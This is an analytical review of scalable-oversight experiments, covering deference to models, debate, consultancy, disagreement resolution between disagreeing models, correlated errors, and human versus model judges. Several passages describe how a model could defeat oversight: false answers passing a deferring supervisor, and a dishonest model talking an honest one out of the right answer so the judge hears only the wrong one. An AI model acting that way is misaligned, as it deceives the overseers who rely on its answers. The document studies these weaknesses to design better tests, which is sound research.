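Answering the questions one knows and deferring to the model on the rest works best when people and models can answer different questions. If a person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right on a share m of all questions, this strategy beats the model alone by k × (1 − m), provided the model is no less accurate on the questions the person does not know. For the MMLU participants, the gain is about 18 percentage points. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the same people would add about 4 points.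 They would add nothing if the model correctly answered every question they knew.

Even now, non-experts can add little to an adviser's accuracy on GPQA. If those who tried the questions knew about 12% of the answers, they could raise the score of an adviser that is right 84% of the time by only about 2 points.

Judging the arguments also helps less as the adviser becomes more accurate. In the preliminary experiment, participants were about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. This would raise accuracy only if the adviser were right less than about 68% of the time. To improve on an adviser that is right 95% of the time, a judge would have to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, and more than 99 times as likely if the adviser is right 99% of the time.

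A supervisor who wants the highest score will stop questioning a good enough model. The score then rises only because the model improves, and nobody catches its remaining errors. If the model gave false answers on the few questions where it had something to gain, a supervisor who always deferred would accept them all. Training on that supervisor's approval would not reduce these false answers, because they would be rewarded as much as true ones.

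Debate can have this problem too. Recchia and colleagues point out that judges often know, or can guess, which answer the model would give, and may favour it before the debate begins. For example, a judge deciding whether a generally reliable model is telling the truth about its own goals may be inclined to believe it from the start. They suggest that future experiments show judges the model's answer first, to test whether a protocol can overcome that bias.

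The researcher who defended random assignment also suggested concentrating supervision on the questions the model gets wrong. This would bring the odds that the model is right back towards 50-50 and make judging worthwhile again. Without an answer key, supervisors would need some other sign of which questions those are, such as disagreement between two models.

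## Debates between models that disagree on expert-level questions

When two models give different answers, a supervisor knows that at least one of them is wrong. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested only questions on which two models disagreed. They compared debate with disagreement resolution, in which the two models try to settle the matter between themselves before a judge decides. On average, judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate. The judges were small language models, and they contributed very little to the 62.1% accuracy.

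### Questions that exactly one model gets right

Jiang and colleagues gave two strong models the same multiple-choice questions separately. They kept a question only if the models chose different answers and one of the answers was right. This left 620 cases:

- 227 from GPQA.
- 225 from SuperGPQA, a larger set covering 285 graduate-level disciplines.
- 168 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions meant to test the limits of AI models.

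One pair of models was OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemma-3-4B.

In most earlier experiments, researchers assigned one debater the wrong answer. Here, the model defending the wrong answer had given that answer itself, so it was mistaken but not lying. This keeps debaters from giving up on answers they don't believe, but it also means neither model was trying to deceive the judge.

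Exactly one model in each pair is right on every question, so the two models' scores add up to 100%. On GPQA, the stronger model was Claude in one pair, with 60.3%, and Kimi in the other, with 65.4%. A judge who flips a coin between the two answers scores 50%. A judge who knows which model is stronger and always picks its answer matches that model's score without reading any arguments.

### The four conditions

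In the first condition, the judge answers alone and sees all the options. In the second, each model writes five rounds of argument for its own answer without seeing the other model's arguments. This is the double consultancy from the self-play study, except that each model argues for an answer it chose. In the third, the models debate for five rounds and must defend their original answers to the end. The judge reads each debate in both orders, and the researchers average the results.

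Disagreement resolution is the fourth condition. It lasts up to five turns, and on each turn both models do the following:

1. Read the other model's latest answer and reasoning.
2. List the points on which the two conflict and decide who has the stronger argument on each.
3. Keep their answer or adopt the other model's.
4. Write out their reasoning again and rate their confidence as low, medium or high.

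The discussion stops as soon as the models agree. The judge then sees both final positions and can accept or overrule a shared answer. The aim is to find the crux, the disputed premise or step that the disagreement depends on. Jiang and colleagues took the idea from human mediation, in which a mediator helps the parties reach agreement without ruling on who is right.

In one example of the method, Claude and GPT-4o discussed a puzzle about making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. They had to choose which of five options is a correct intermediate result. Claude chose 3/7, which is right because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24, and GPT-4o chose 6. After reading each other's reasoning, they swapped answers, and on the second turn they swapped back. On the third turn, Claude kept 3/7 and GPT-4o switched to it, so the discussion ended with the right answer.

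On that last turn, Claude explained that GPT-4o's calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, leaves out one of the sevens. This omission is the key point of disagreement, but GPT-4o changed its answer on the same turn, without having read the explanation. If GPT-4o had kept 6 on the first turn, the two models would have agreed on the wrong answer and stopped there.

### Results on GPQA

The table shows judge accuracy on the GPQA questions, with the score for always trusting the stronger model in the last column.

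| Models | Judge | Judge alone | Two advisers | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | GPT-4o-mini | 24.6% | 60.9% | 63.9% | 67.5% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | Gemma-3-4B | 26.2% | 52.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% | 60.3% |
| GLM and Kimi | GPT-4o-mini | 22.8% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% | 65.4% |
| GLM and Kimi | Gemma-3-4B | 22.8% | 45.2% | 46.8% | 74.3% | 65.4% |

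Judges working alone did about as well as guessing among four options. Part of the improvement in the other conditions comes from hearing two answers, one of which is right. This would raise a guessing judge's accuracy from 25% to 50%.

After debates, Gemma did no better than chance, and GPT-4o-mini beat trusting the stronger model by less than 4 points. Disagreement resolution beat trusting the stronger model by 6 to 12 points in all four rows. Its lead over debate is statistically significant in every row except the first.

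The lead over the stronger model is less certain, and the paper reports no significance test for it. In the first row, the lead is 9 questions out of 126, which would be significant only if the final answer differed from Claude's original answer on no more than about 21 questions. The true number may well be higher, because Claude often changed its answer. The 12-question lead in the third row would be significant with up to about 37 such differences.

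Jiang and colleagues have better evidence from a second test, in which they randomly removed questions until each model in a pair was right about half the time, so that always trusting the same model would score about 50%. On GPQA, disagreement resolution scored 66% and 68% with GPT-4o and Claude, and 75% and 76.5% with GLM and Kimi. The samples contained at most 100 and 70 questions, but these scores are well above chance. On graduate-level science, the models' discussions tended to move them towards the truth.

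### Results on the other two question sets

The same table for SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is less encouraging:

| Questions and models | Judge | Two advisers | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA, GPT-4o and Claude | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 68.3% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| SuperGPQA, GPT-4o and Claude | Gemma-3-4B | 61.4% | 52.0% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
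| SuperGPQA, GLM and Kimi | GPT-4o-mini | 52.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 68.1% |
| SuperGPQA, GLM and Kimi | Gemma-3-4B | 56.9% | 46.2% | 66.7% | 68.1% |
| HLE, GPT-4o and Claude | GPT-4o-mini | 58.0% | 34.7% | 38.6% | 63.6% |
| HLE, GPT-4o and Claude | Gemma-3-4B | 56.8% | 44.3% | 37.5% | 63.6% |
| HLE, GLM and Kimi | GPT-4o-mini | 51.2% | 32.6% | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| HLE, GLM and Kimi | Gemma-3-4B | 55.0% | 41.3% | 62.5% | 61.2% |

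Disagreement resolution beat the stronger model in only one of these eight rows, by a single question. Across all three question sets, always trusting the stronger model would have scored 64.6%, compared with 62.1% for disagreement resolution.

The discussions reduced accuracy the most when GPT-4o and Claude were paired on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude began with the right answer on 56 of the 88 questions, but after its discussions with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini's final answer was right on 34. Even in the rebalanced test, this pair scored 34% to 36% on Humanity's Last Exam, while GLM and Kimi scored about 50%.

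Debate did even worse overall, averaging 49.2% across the three question sets, while two independent advisers averaged 57.0% and scored higher in eight of the twelve comparisons. Kenton and colleagues had found that extra rounds of debate made little difference, but here the judges usually did better when the models couldn't reply to each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest that judges may find it hard to follow an exchange over several turns on the most complex questions. Length alone can't explain the difference, since the advisers also wrote five rounds each. The judges' instructions may also have mattered, because in the adviser setup they told the judge to look for specific things such as inconsistent definitions and units.

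On Humanity's Last Exam, every debate score was below 50%, the score expected from guessing between the two answers. The wrong answers to very hard questions may often sound more plausible than the right ones, and five rounds of argument may make this worse.

### How little the judge decides

In discussions judged by GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude ended up agreeing in 365 of 367 cases, and GLM and Kimi in 242 of 252. GPT-4o-mini could have overruled any of these 607 shared answers, but it accepted 605. Its accuracy scores imply that at least 215 of the accepted answers were wrong, so it rejected at most two of the wrong answers the models agreed on.

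The score for disagreement resolution depends on how often the models happen to agree on the right answer, just as the score depends on the model when a judge defers to a single adviser. Changing the judge from GPT-4o-mini to Gemma never moved the disagreement resolution score by more than 4 points. The same change moved the debate score by 4 to 22 points, because in debate the judge had to choose an answer.

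Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends mainly on the two models, and see this as an advantage when the judge is weak. They also tried GPT-4 as a judge, using the GPT-4o and Claude discussions. Disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but trailed by about 3 points with stronger ones. They ranked the judges by how well they answered questions alone, which is a poor guide to judging ability on GPQA. Gemma ranks above GPT-4o-mini because it answered two more questions correctly, but it scored 14 points lower when judging the same debates.

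What matters, then, is whether the models change their minds for good reasons. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* measures two rates that help here. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) uses "resistance" for how often a model keeps a right answer when others push a wrong one, and "receptivity" for how often it gives up a wrong answer when others offer the right one. Jiang and colleagues report how often each model made each kind of move, from which similar rates per turn follow:

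| Model | Keeps a right answer | Gives up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 41% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 73% | 48% |

GPT-4o gave up its answer on about 86% of turns when that answer was right and 87% when it was wrong, so a switch was almost no evidence of whether the answer was correct. If one model always adopts the other's answer, the discussion ends with the first answer that the other model keeps. This happened in the puzzle, where GPT-4o changed its answer on all three turns. The overall results also fit this pattern. When Claude kept an answer, that answer was right 58% of the time, close to the pair's final score of 59% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

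Kimi was noticeably more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, which may be why its pair did better. Discussion worked better on GPQA, which these rates don't show because they combine all three question sets.

Models may also be especially likely to give up a right answer in a two-model discussion. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that models were most likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when no other model agreed with them. When only two models take part and they disagree, the one with the right answer is always in that position.

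### The theorem behind the method

Jiang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Their third theorem says that if the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence is accurate enough, the judge will do at least as well with disagreement resolution as with debate. It makes several assumptions:

- One of the two original answers is right.
- The judge is less capable than the better of the two models.
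- The judge nearly always accepts an answer that both models support. If they still disagree, it nearly always picks one of their answers.
- As the judge's ability falls to zero, its choice between two answers becomes a coin flip.
- The more strongly a model believes an answer is right, the more likely it is to give that answer.

A debate always ends in disagreement, so a very weak judge scores about 50%. In disagreement resolution, the models can agree on the right answer, and the judge then accepts it. The proof therefore has to show that the models will agree on the right answer often enough.

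It does this using β, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model is always at least 50% confident in its answer, each wrong answer adds at least 0.5², or 0.25, to the total before averaging, so the model is wrong at most 4β of the time. If this holds for both models, both are right at least 1 − 8β of the time.

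The paper's formal definition contains a mistake. It defines confidence as the probability a model assigns to the right answer, and the outcome as whether the model chooses that answer. A model that is certain of a wrong answer and chooses it would then have a perfect β of 0. The bound works if confidence means the probability the model assigns to the answer it chooses, which is what the researchers measured in their experiments.

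Even with this correction, the theorem can't explain the results. It guarantees better than a coin flip only if β is below 1/16 (0.0625). The researchers converted "high" confidence to 75%, so a model that was always right and always highly confident would have a β of exactly 0.0625, which is still not low enough. The four models averaged about 0.24 to 0.27 over all their turns, which makes 1 − 8β negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A model that reported 50% confidence every time would have scored 0.25.

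Jiang and colleagues also report that the models were well calibrated when they ended a turn with the right answer and poorly calibrated when they ended with the wrong one. A model that always reported "high" confidence would show the same pattern, scoring 0.0625 when right and 0.5625 when wrong. The models' actual scores were not far from these, so the finding mostly shows that they were confident whether or not they were right.

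### Errors that both models make

The experiment leaves out questions that both models got wrong. A supervisor using disagreement resolution would still face these questions, and if both models chose the same wrong answer, they would have nothing to debate. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap" and warn that it could lead people to rely too heavily on the models.

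Models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

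Suppose two models are both right on 72% of questions, only one is right on 16%, and both are wrong on 12%. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, they share an error on about 7% of all questions. If debate led the judge to the right answer on 75% of the questions where only one model is right, errors would remain on another 4% of all questions. The shared errors would be the larger problem, but an experiment that only includes disagreements would never detect them.

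Choosing models that are less alike may help. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured the similarity of 38 models' writing by how much space a compression program saved when it stored their texts together. Pairs that wrote less alike tended to share fewer wrong answers on other tests. The link was strongest, though still moderate, on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond.

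Discussion can also create shared errors. For each of three small models, *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared three copies that discussed a question with three that reconsidered it independently for the same number of rounds. After discussion, all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often. Accuracy was only about one point higher than with a simple vote before the discussion, and for one model even this gain was uncertain.

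Jiang and colleagues did not include a condition in which each model reconsidered alone, so it is hard to tell how much the discussions on GPQA helped and how much the models gained from a second chance to think. The comparison by Batra and colleagues also shows why a supervisor shouldn't count agreement after a discussion as two separate opinions. After twelve rounds, their three copies together were worth little more than one independent voter.

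### The case for cooperation

The argument for disagreement resolution is that debate rewards models for persuading the judge, whether or not they are right. A debater who realizes halfway through that the opponent is right has to keep arguing, and the judge never learns of the change of mind. If the models can concede, many disagreements caused by simple mistakes should be resolved before they reach the judge.

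*Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) had made a similar case about finding mistakes in another model's work. In competitive debates, debaters misstated the requirements of the task, exaggerated their confidence and steered the discussion towards irrelevant points. Judges of these debates did up to 15% worse than a single model working alone. They did up to 4% better than a single model when the debaters were told to fill gaps in each other's arguments.

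But Chen and colleagues also warn that a strong model can do worse after accepting a weaker partner's claims, as may have happened to Claude on Humanity's Last Exam. Their debaters were still supposed to criticize each other and check their own claims for errors, and a separate judge made the decision. Their results support cooperation between debaters more than they support letting them agree on an answer.

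*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a form of debate in which the critic may agree with the other model. In a discussion of the paper, a reader with experience of earlier debate experiments objected to cooperative designs. The reader argued that scalable oversight research needs to test the adversarial setting, and that other designs only show how to get better answers by arranging models differently. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial and said they wanted to test both kinds under training.

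### What a test with a dishonest model would have to show

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that debate and disagreement resolution are "similarly vulnerable" to a dishonest model. This seems to understate how vulnerable disagreement resolution is. In a debate, the judge hears the right answer as long as one debater defends it. But in disagreement resolution, a dishonest model can talk the honest one out of the right answer, so that the judge hears only the wrong one.

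If a dishonest model never changes its answer, the honest model has to hold out for all five turns, since the discussion ends as soon as it gives in. If Kimi kept a right answer 73% of the time on each turn, as it did with GLM, it would last all five turns about 21% of the time. Claude, at 56% per turn, would last about 5% of the time. These estimates may be too low because they treat each turn as independent, and a model that has held out for three turns is probably more likely than average to hold out for a fourth. But they may also be too high, because GLM and GPT-4o were not trying to mislead anyone, and a capable liar might be harder to resist.

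GPT-4o seems particularly easy to mislead. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tested it on questions where it had tended to abandon a right answer, this time showing it wrong answers from other models. It adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when it saw only the answer, and 87% of the time when it also saw false reasoning written for that question.

Jiang and colleagues told one model to flatter the other and win its agreement, which barely changed the results on GPQA. Having a model send the most persuasive of two or four arguments also made little difference. But in both tests, the model started from its own answer. A real test would assign one model a wrong answer, tell it to win by any means, and let the other change its answer.

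For disagreement resolution to beat ordinary debate, the honest model would have to keep the right answer often enough, and the judge would have to choose correctly often enough in the disagreements that remain. Let h be the chance that the honest model holds out and q the judge's accuracy when it does. The judge's overall accuracy is about h × q, because the judge almost never rejects an answer both models give. If ordinary debate against the same liar scored 60% and the honest model held out 80% of the time, q would have to be above 75%, so finding the crux would have to make the judge's decision much easier.

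Telling the honest model never to give in would raise h to 100%, but it would also turn the method into a debate with a list of disputed points. A test should therefore also report how often the same model gives up a wrong answer when its partner is right. It should include cases in which both models defend the same wrong answer, to see whether the judge rejects those answers more often than right answers that both models defend.

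Training could make the problem worse. If developers rewarded models whenever a judge like GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer, the models would earn almost the full reward by agreeing on anything. Elasky and colleagues plan to give no reward for agreement and to penalize both models when they agree on a wrong answer. But a supervisor without an answer key can't apply that penalty, because it requires knowing that the answer is wrong.

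## Members of the public judging debates on science and technology

Every judge in the experiments on GPQA was a language model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues had members of the public, and then language models, judge debates about science and technology. People were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. People who questioned a single consultant did not improve, and neither did most of the models.

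The contrast between people and models is weaker than the title suggests, because the models already knew most of the answers. The evidence that debate beat consultancy is also weaker than it looks.

### Claims about little-known technologies

The researchers chose ten developments they expected the public to know little about, such as nuclear fusion, mirror molecules, exascale computers and images of black holes. For each one, they wrote a true and a false general claim, usually that the thing exists or that it doesn't. They then wrote ten pairs of specific claims per topic, for a total of 100 pairs.

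For supersonic aircraft, the general question is whether people have ever built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. One of the specific pairs of claims is about American policy in the 1970s. The true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false claim is that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest when the idea proved unworkable.

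Each false specific claim fits the false general claim, so someone who thinks no supersonic airliner ever flew will tend to choose the wrong account of American policy. Carro and colleagues therefore asked people the general question first to find judges who started with a mistaken belief, and aimed for equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

The researchers took the true claims from sources such as NASA and invented the false ones. No specialist checked the claims, whereas experts validated the exam questions in GPQA. Some of the answers are open to dispute. For example, the answer key lists as true the claim that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", but a specialist might disagree, depending on how complete a printed organ has to be.

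These judges' task was also simpler. They only had to decide which of two short accounts was true, whereas a GPQA question usually requires some reasoning within a field.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each debater wrote three arguments of up to 100 words, at the same time as its opponent. Debaters had to stay consistent with the general claim behind their side and could not concede. They had no hidden text to quote from.

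In the debate about American policy, the honest debater says that Concorde, a British-French airliner, entered service in 1976 and that a 1973 ban kept it off profitable routes across America. The dishonest debater replies that nobody can ban something that doesn't really exist. Unless the judge has already heard of Concorde, they must guess which debater is making things up.

In the consultancies, one copy of Opus 4.5 argued for an assigned claim over three rounds while the judge asked questions. As in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, consultancy judges read about half as much argument as debate judges.

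About 690 people, recruited through the website Prolific, each took part in only one debate or consultancy. The researchers told them not to look anything up. They kept 507 responses after removing people who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast, and sometimes removed others at random to even out the two belief groups.

### How much people learned from the debates

In the main debate condition, 38 of the 92 judges chose the true claim before the debate and 53 chose it afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong claim to the right one, and four switched from the right claim to the wrong one. The change remains statistically significant after correction for the many tests in the paper (p = 0.028).

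But these judges started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so their accuracy might have risen even if the debates had taught them nothing. If they had all ignored the debate and flipped a coin the second time, accuracy would have risen to about 50%, which would account for more than half of the 16-point gain.

The individual answers show that people did better than they would have by switching at random. Of those who started out wrong, 35% switched, compared with 11% of those who started out right. Random switching would have made these rates equal. If 11% is the rate at which people switch for no good reason, such switching alone would have raised accuracy only to about 43%.

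It is harder to say how large the real gain is. By itself, a final accuracy of 57.6% among 92 people is not significantly better than guessing (p is about 0.18). However, two other groups read debates of the same kind and answered individually before going on to discuss them. Combining all three gives a steadier estimate:

| Condition | People | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
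| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, then a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

The combined gain is about 10 points, and the final accuracy is clearly above chance (p ≈ 0.002). The 16-point gain in the paper's abstract comes from the group that happened to start lowest. In the combined results, people who had read a debate were still wrong about 40% of the time.

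In the debate-only group, accuracy improved the most among people with the wrong general belief, from 20% to 44%. Among those with the right general belief, it rose from 62% to 70%.

Another 89 people read a debate about one pair of claims and then answered a question about a different pair from the same topic. After the debate about American policy, for example, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or only a test flight. These people were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who answered about the claims they had just seen debated. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions.

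This evidence is weak because the score is not significantly above chance, and the uncertainty in the comparison ranges from 13 points worse to 15 points better. If the effect is real, it is probably due largely to sets of questions that share a decisive fact. For example, a judge who learns that supersonic airliners flew can reject many of the false claims in that topic. GPQA questions do not come in sets like this.

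### Debate compared with consultancy

Of the 80 people who questioned a consultant, 41 were right beforehand and 39 afterwards, a fall from 51.25% to 48.75%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not, but they do not report a direct test of the difference between the two groups of human judges. Without that test, a significant change in one group and no significant change in the other do not show that the groups differ.

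By a rough calculation from the reported figures, the debate judges were 8.9 points more accurate than the consultancy judges after the sessions, but the difference is not significant (p is about 0.25). If all 324 debate judges are included, the difference is 9.9 points, which is still not significant (p is about 0.11).

The two groups differ more in how much their accuracy changed. It rose by 16.3 points with debate and fell by 2.5 points with consultancy, a difference of 18.8 points that would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance (p is about 0.03). However, 10 of those points reflect the debate group's lower accuracy before anyone had read an argument. The consultancy group had more people with the right general belief (60%, compared with 51%). Even among people with the wrong general belief, initial accuracy on the specific claim was 37.5% in the consultancy group and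 20% in the debate group.

The researchers also paid the debate judges more, £16.93 an hour on average compared with £11.48, and better-paid judges may have read more carefully.

Debate probably still had a real advantage. Final accuracy was 70% with debate and 58% with consultancy among people with the right general belief, and 44% and 34% among those with the wrong one. The lead is also about the same size as the 10 points that Khan and colleagues found with human judges on the QuALITY stories. The experiment was too small to confirm it, since an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two separate groups requires about 390 people in each.

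The consultancy judges often changed their minds, but they were about as likely to switch from a right answer (44%) as from a wrong one (41%). One would expect this if judges tended to follow the consultant, who argued for the wrong claim about half the time. Their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, more than in debate, where it rose from 58% to 68%.

### Votes and discussions among judges

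Nearly all earlier debate experiments used one judge per question. Carro and colleagues also tested whether combining several judges' votes improves accuracy. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

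If each judge is right with probability a, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a). For judges who are right 58.6% of the time after a debate, this gives 62.8%, which is about 4 percentage points higher and almost exactly what the researchers observed.

The reported gain of nearly 20 points looks much larger because of majority voting. When each judge is right less than half the time, the majority is right even less often, so voting exaggerates the improvement when judges start slightly below 50% and end slightly above it. The benefit of weighting votes by confidence is also uncertain, since it produced 47 correct groups instead of 45.

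Voting does little to correct a misconception that most judges share. After the debates, groups voted correctly 83% of the time when most members had the right general belief, but 42% of the time when most had the wrong one. Adding judges who share the misconception would probably make the vote less accurate.

Discussion did not significantly improve people's accuracy. Groups of two to four talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, while one of the researchers encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another version, each person discussed the debate with two language models, one assigned to each claim, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant. People became about 5 points more confident in both versions.

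Confidence was more informative right after the debates, before any discussion. Judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in this analysis. A supervisor could accept the confident verdicts and send the other questions for further checking. But raising the threshold to 85% increased accuracy only to 75% and kept just 28% of the judgments, so the most confident judges were still overconfident.

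### Language models reading the same debates

The researchers gave the debates to eight language models, showing each debate in both orders. This table gives the results for models with no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
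| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Claude's fall narrowly misses the threshold (p = 0.068).

All five large models were far more accurate after the debates than people were. The paper's title refers to which judges improved, and people had much more room to improve. The models had probably learned most of these facts in training, so a debate could mainly change their answers from right to wrong.

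Claude Sonnet 4 and the people in the debate-only group each abandoned 10.5% of their initially correct answers. Claude had started with 85% of its answers correct and the people with 41%, so Claude lost many more correct answers at the same rate. If the people had started at Claude's 85.3% and changed their minds at the rates they actually did, their accuracy would also have fallen, to about 81.5%. At those rates, debate raises accuracy only for judges who start below about 77%.

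The comparison is rough because people who knew more would probably be harder to talk out of a right answer. Claude was still a worse judge than the people, since it corrected only 18% of its wrong answers and they corrected 35% of theirs. GPT-5.2 did better than people on both measures, correcting 43% of its wrong answers and abandoning about 1% of its right ones.

The small models, Gemma and Llama, knew more about these topics than the participants did but were much worse at weighing the arguments. If Gemma had changed its answers at the same rates as the participants, its accuracy would have risen slightly, to about 74%. Instead, it fell below chance, partly because Gemma favoured whichever side came first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true claim came first and 27.3% when the false claim did. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%.

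Carro and colleagues told the models to hold either the true or the false general belief, so that the models would start out wrong as often as people did. This lowered the large models' starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. After debates, two of the five improved significantly, GPT-4o by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, which is about as much as people improved in the combined figures. The other three changed by less than 2 points.

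These results are hard to interpret because the models were role-playing assigned beliefs. They were instructed to ignore their general knowledge and judge from the assigned belief and the debate, but also to revise that belief if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that stuck to a false belief may have been responding to what the researchers seemed to want. The experiment therefore compares people who lacked the facts with models that either had them or were role-playing not having them.

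The researchers also had these models discuss debates in panels. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven judges, drawn at random from several models, improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the panels of Claude copies, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority. Those who were right gave in somewhat more often than those who were wrong, though the difference was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive.

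A participant who asked Gemini 3 Flash for its answer and copied it would have been right about 93% of the time, while people who read a debate were right less than 60% of the time. On these questions, people would therefore have done much better with open consultancy from a model that was trying to be right. This does not make debate useless, because it is meant for cases where nobody can trust the model's own answer.

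### People with strong opinions about Covid

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which few people have firm views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues instead chose a topic on which many people have firm views, Covid-19. They tested 121 claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. The claims came from an existing dataset in which experts had checked each one against scientific papers, so the answer key is more reliable than Carro and colleagues' own.

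The researchers surveyed 650 people and chose as judges 34 with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants. It could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side, but the judges could not open the pages. The judges could ask questions over three rounds in both protocols.

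The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind:

| Judges | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Skeptical views | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

Debate led by 10 points overall (p < 0.01). The two sets of sessions began at similar levels, so the lead is not due to one group starting lower.

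Debate's lead over consultancy was 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 points for skeptics, and the 5-point lead was not significant. The two groups were about equally accurate after debates, so the difference in the lead came from how they responded to consultants. People with mainstream views believed 71% of the consultants who argued for the wrong answer, while skeptics believed 53%. Both groups believed more than 80% of the consultants who were right. Perhaps skeptics are warier of what an AI tells them. However, the evidence for a difference between the groups is weak. The difference was not significant (p = 0.13) in a statistical model that allowed for repeated answers from the same person.

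The main weakness is how the researchers chose the debate judges. They ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 people to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had also already practised the task. Their starting accuracy was barely higher than in the consultancies, but starting accuracy mostly reflects what people know about Covid, not how well they weigh arguments. Comparing the same 51 people under both protocols would remove the effect of selection, though not of practice.

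Each person also judged several claims, so the 448 debates are not independent results. The overall p-value appears to have been calculated as if they were, which makes the lead look more certain than it is.

Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives a baseline of 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate, slightly better than that baseline, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, considerably worse than it.

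The first version of the paper used only model judges for claims about climate change. The version published at NeurIPS adds human judges and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. Since the lead on Covid was 10 points, it was presumably smaller on climate.

Rahman and colleagues also found no general advantage for people over models. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates, about the same as people. It was right 78.5% of the time when it used individual participants' survey answers to play their part and the debaters knew who it was playing. Even the small Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.7% after debates, 19 points higher than after consultancy, but the same model lost accuracy after Carro and colleagues' debates. The two experiments used different claims, debaters and instructions, so a model's performance as a judge in one experiment is a poor guide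 to its performance in another.

### The missing test on GPQA

There seems to be no published experiment in which human non-experts judge debates or consultancies on GPQA itself. Carro and colleagues mention none in their 2026 review of earlier work.

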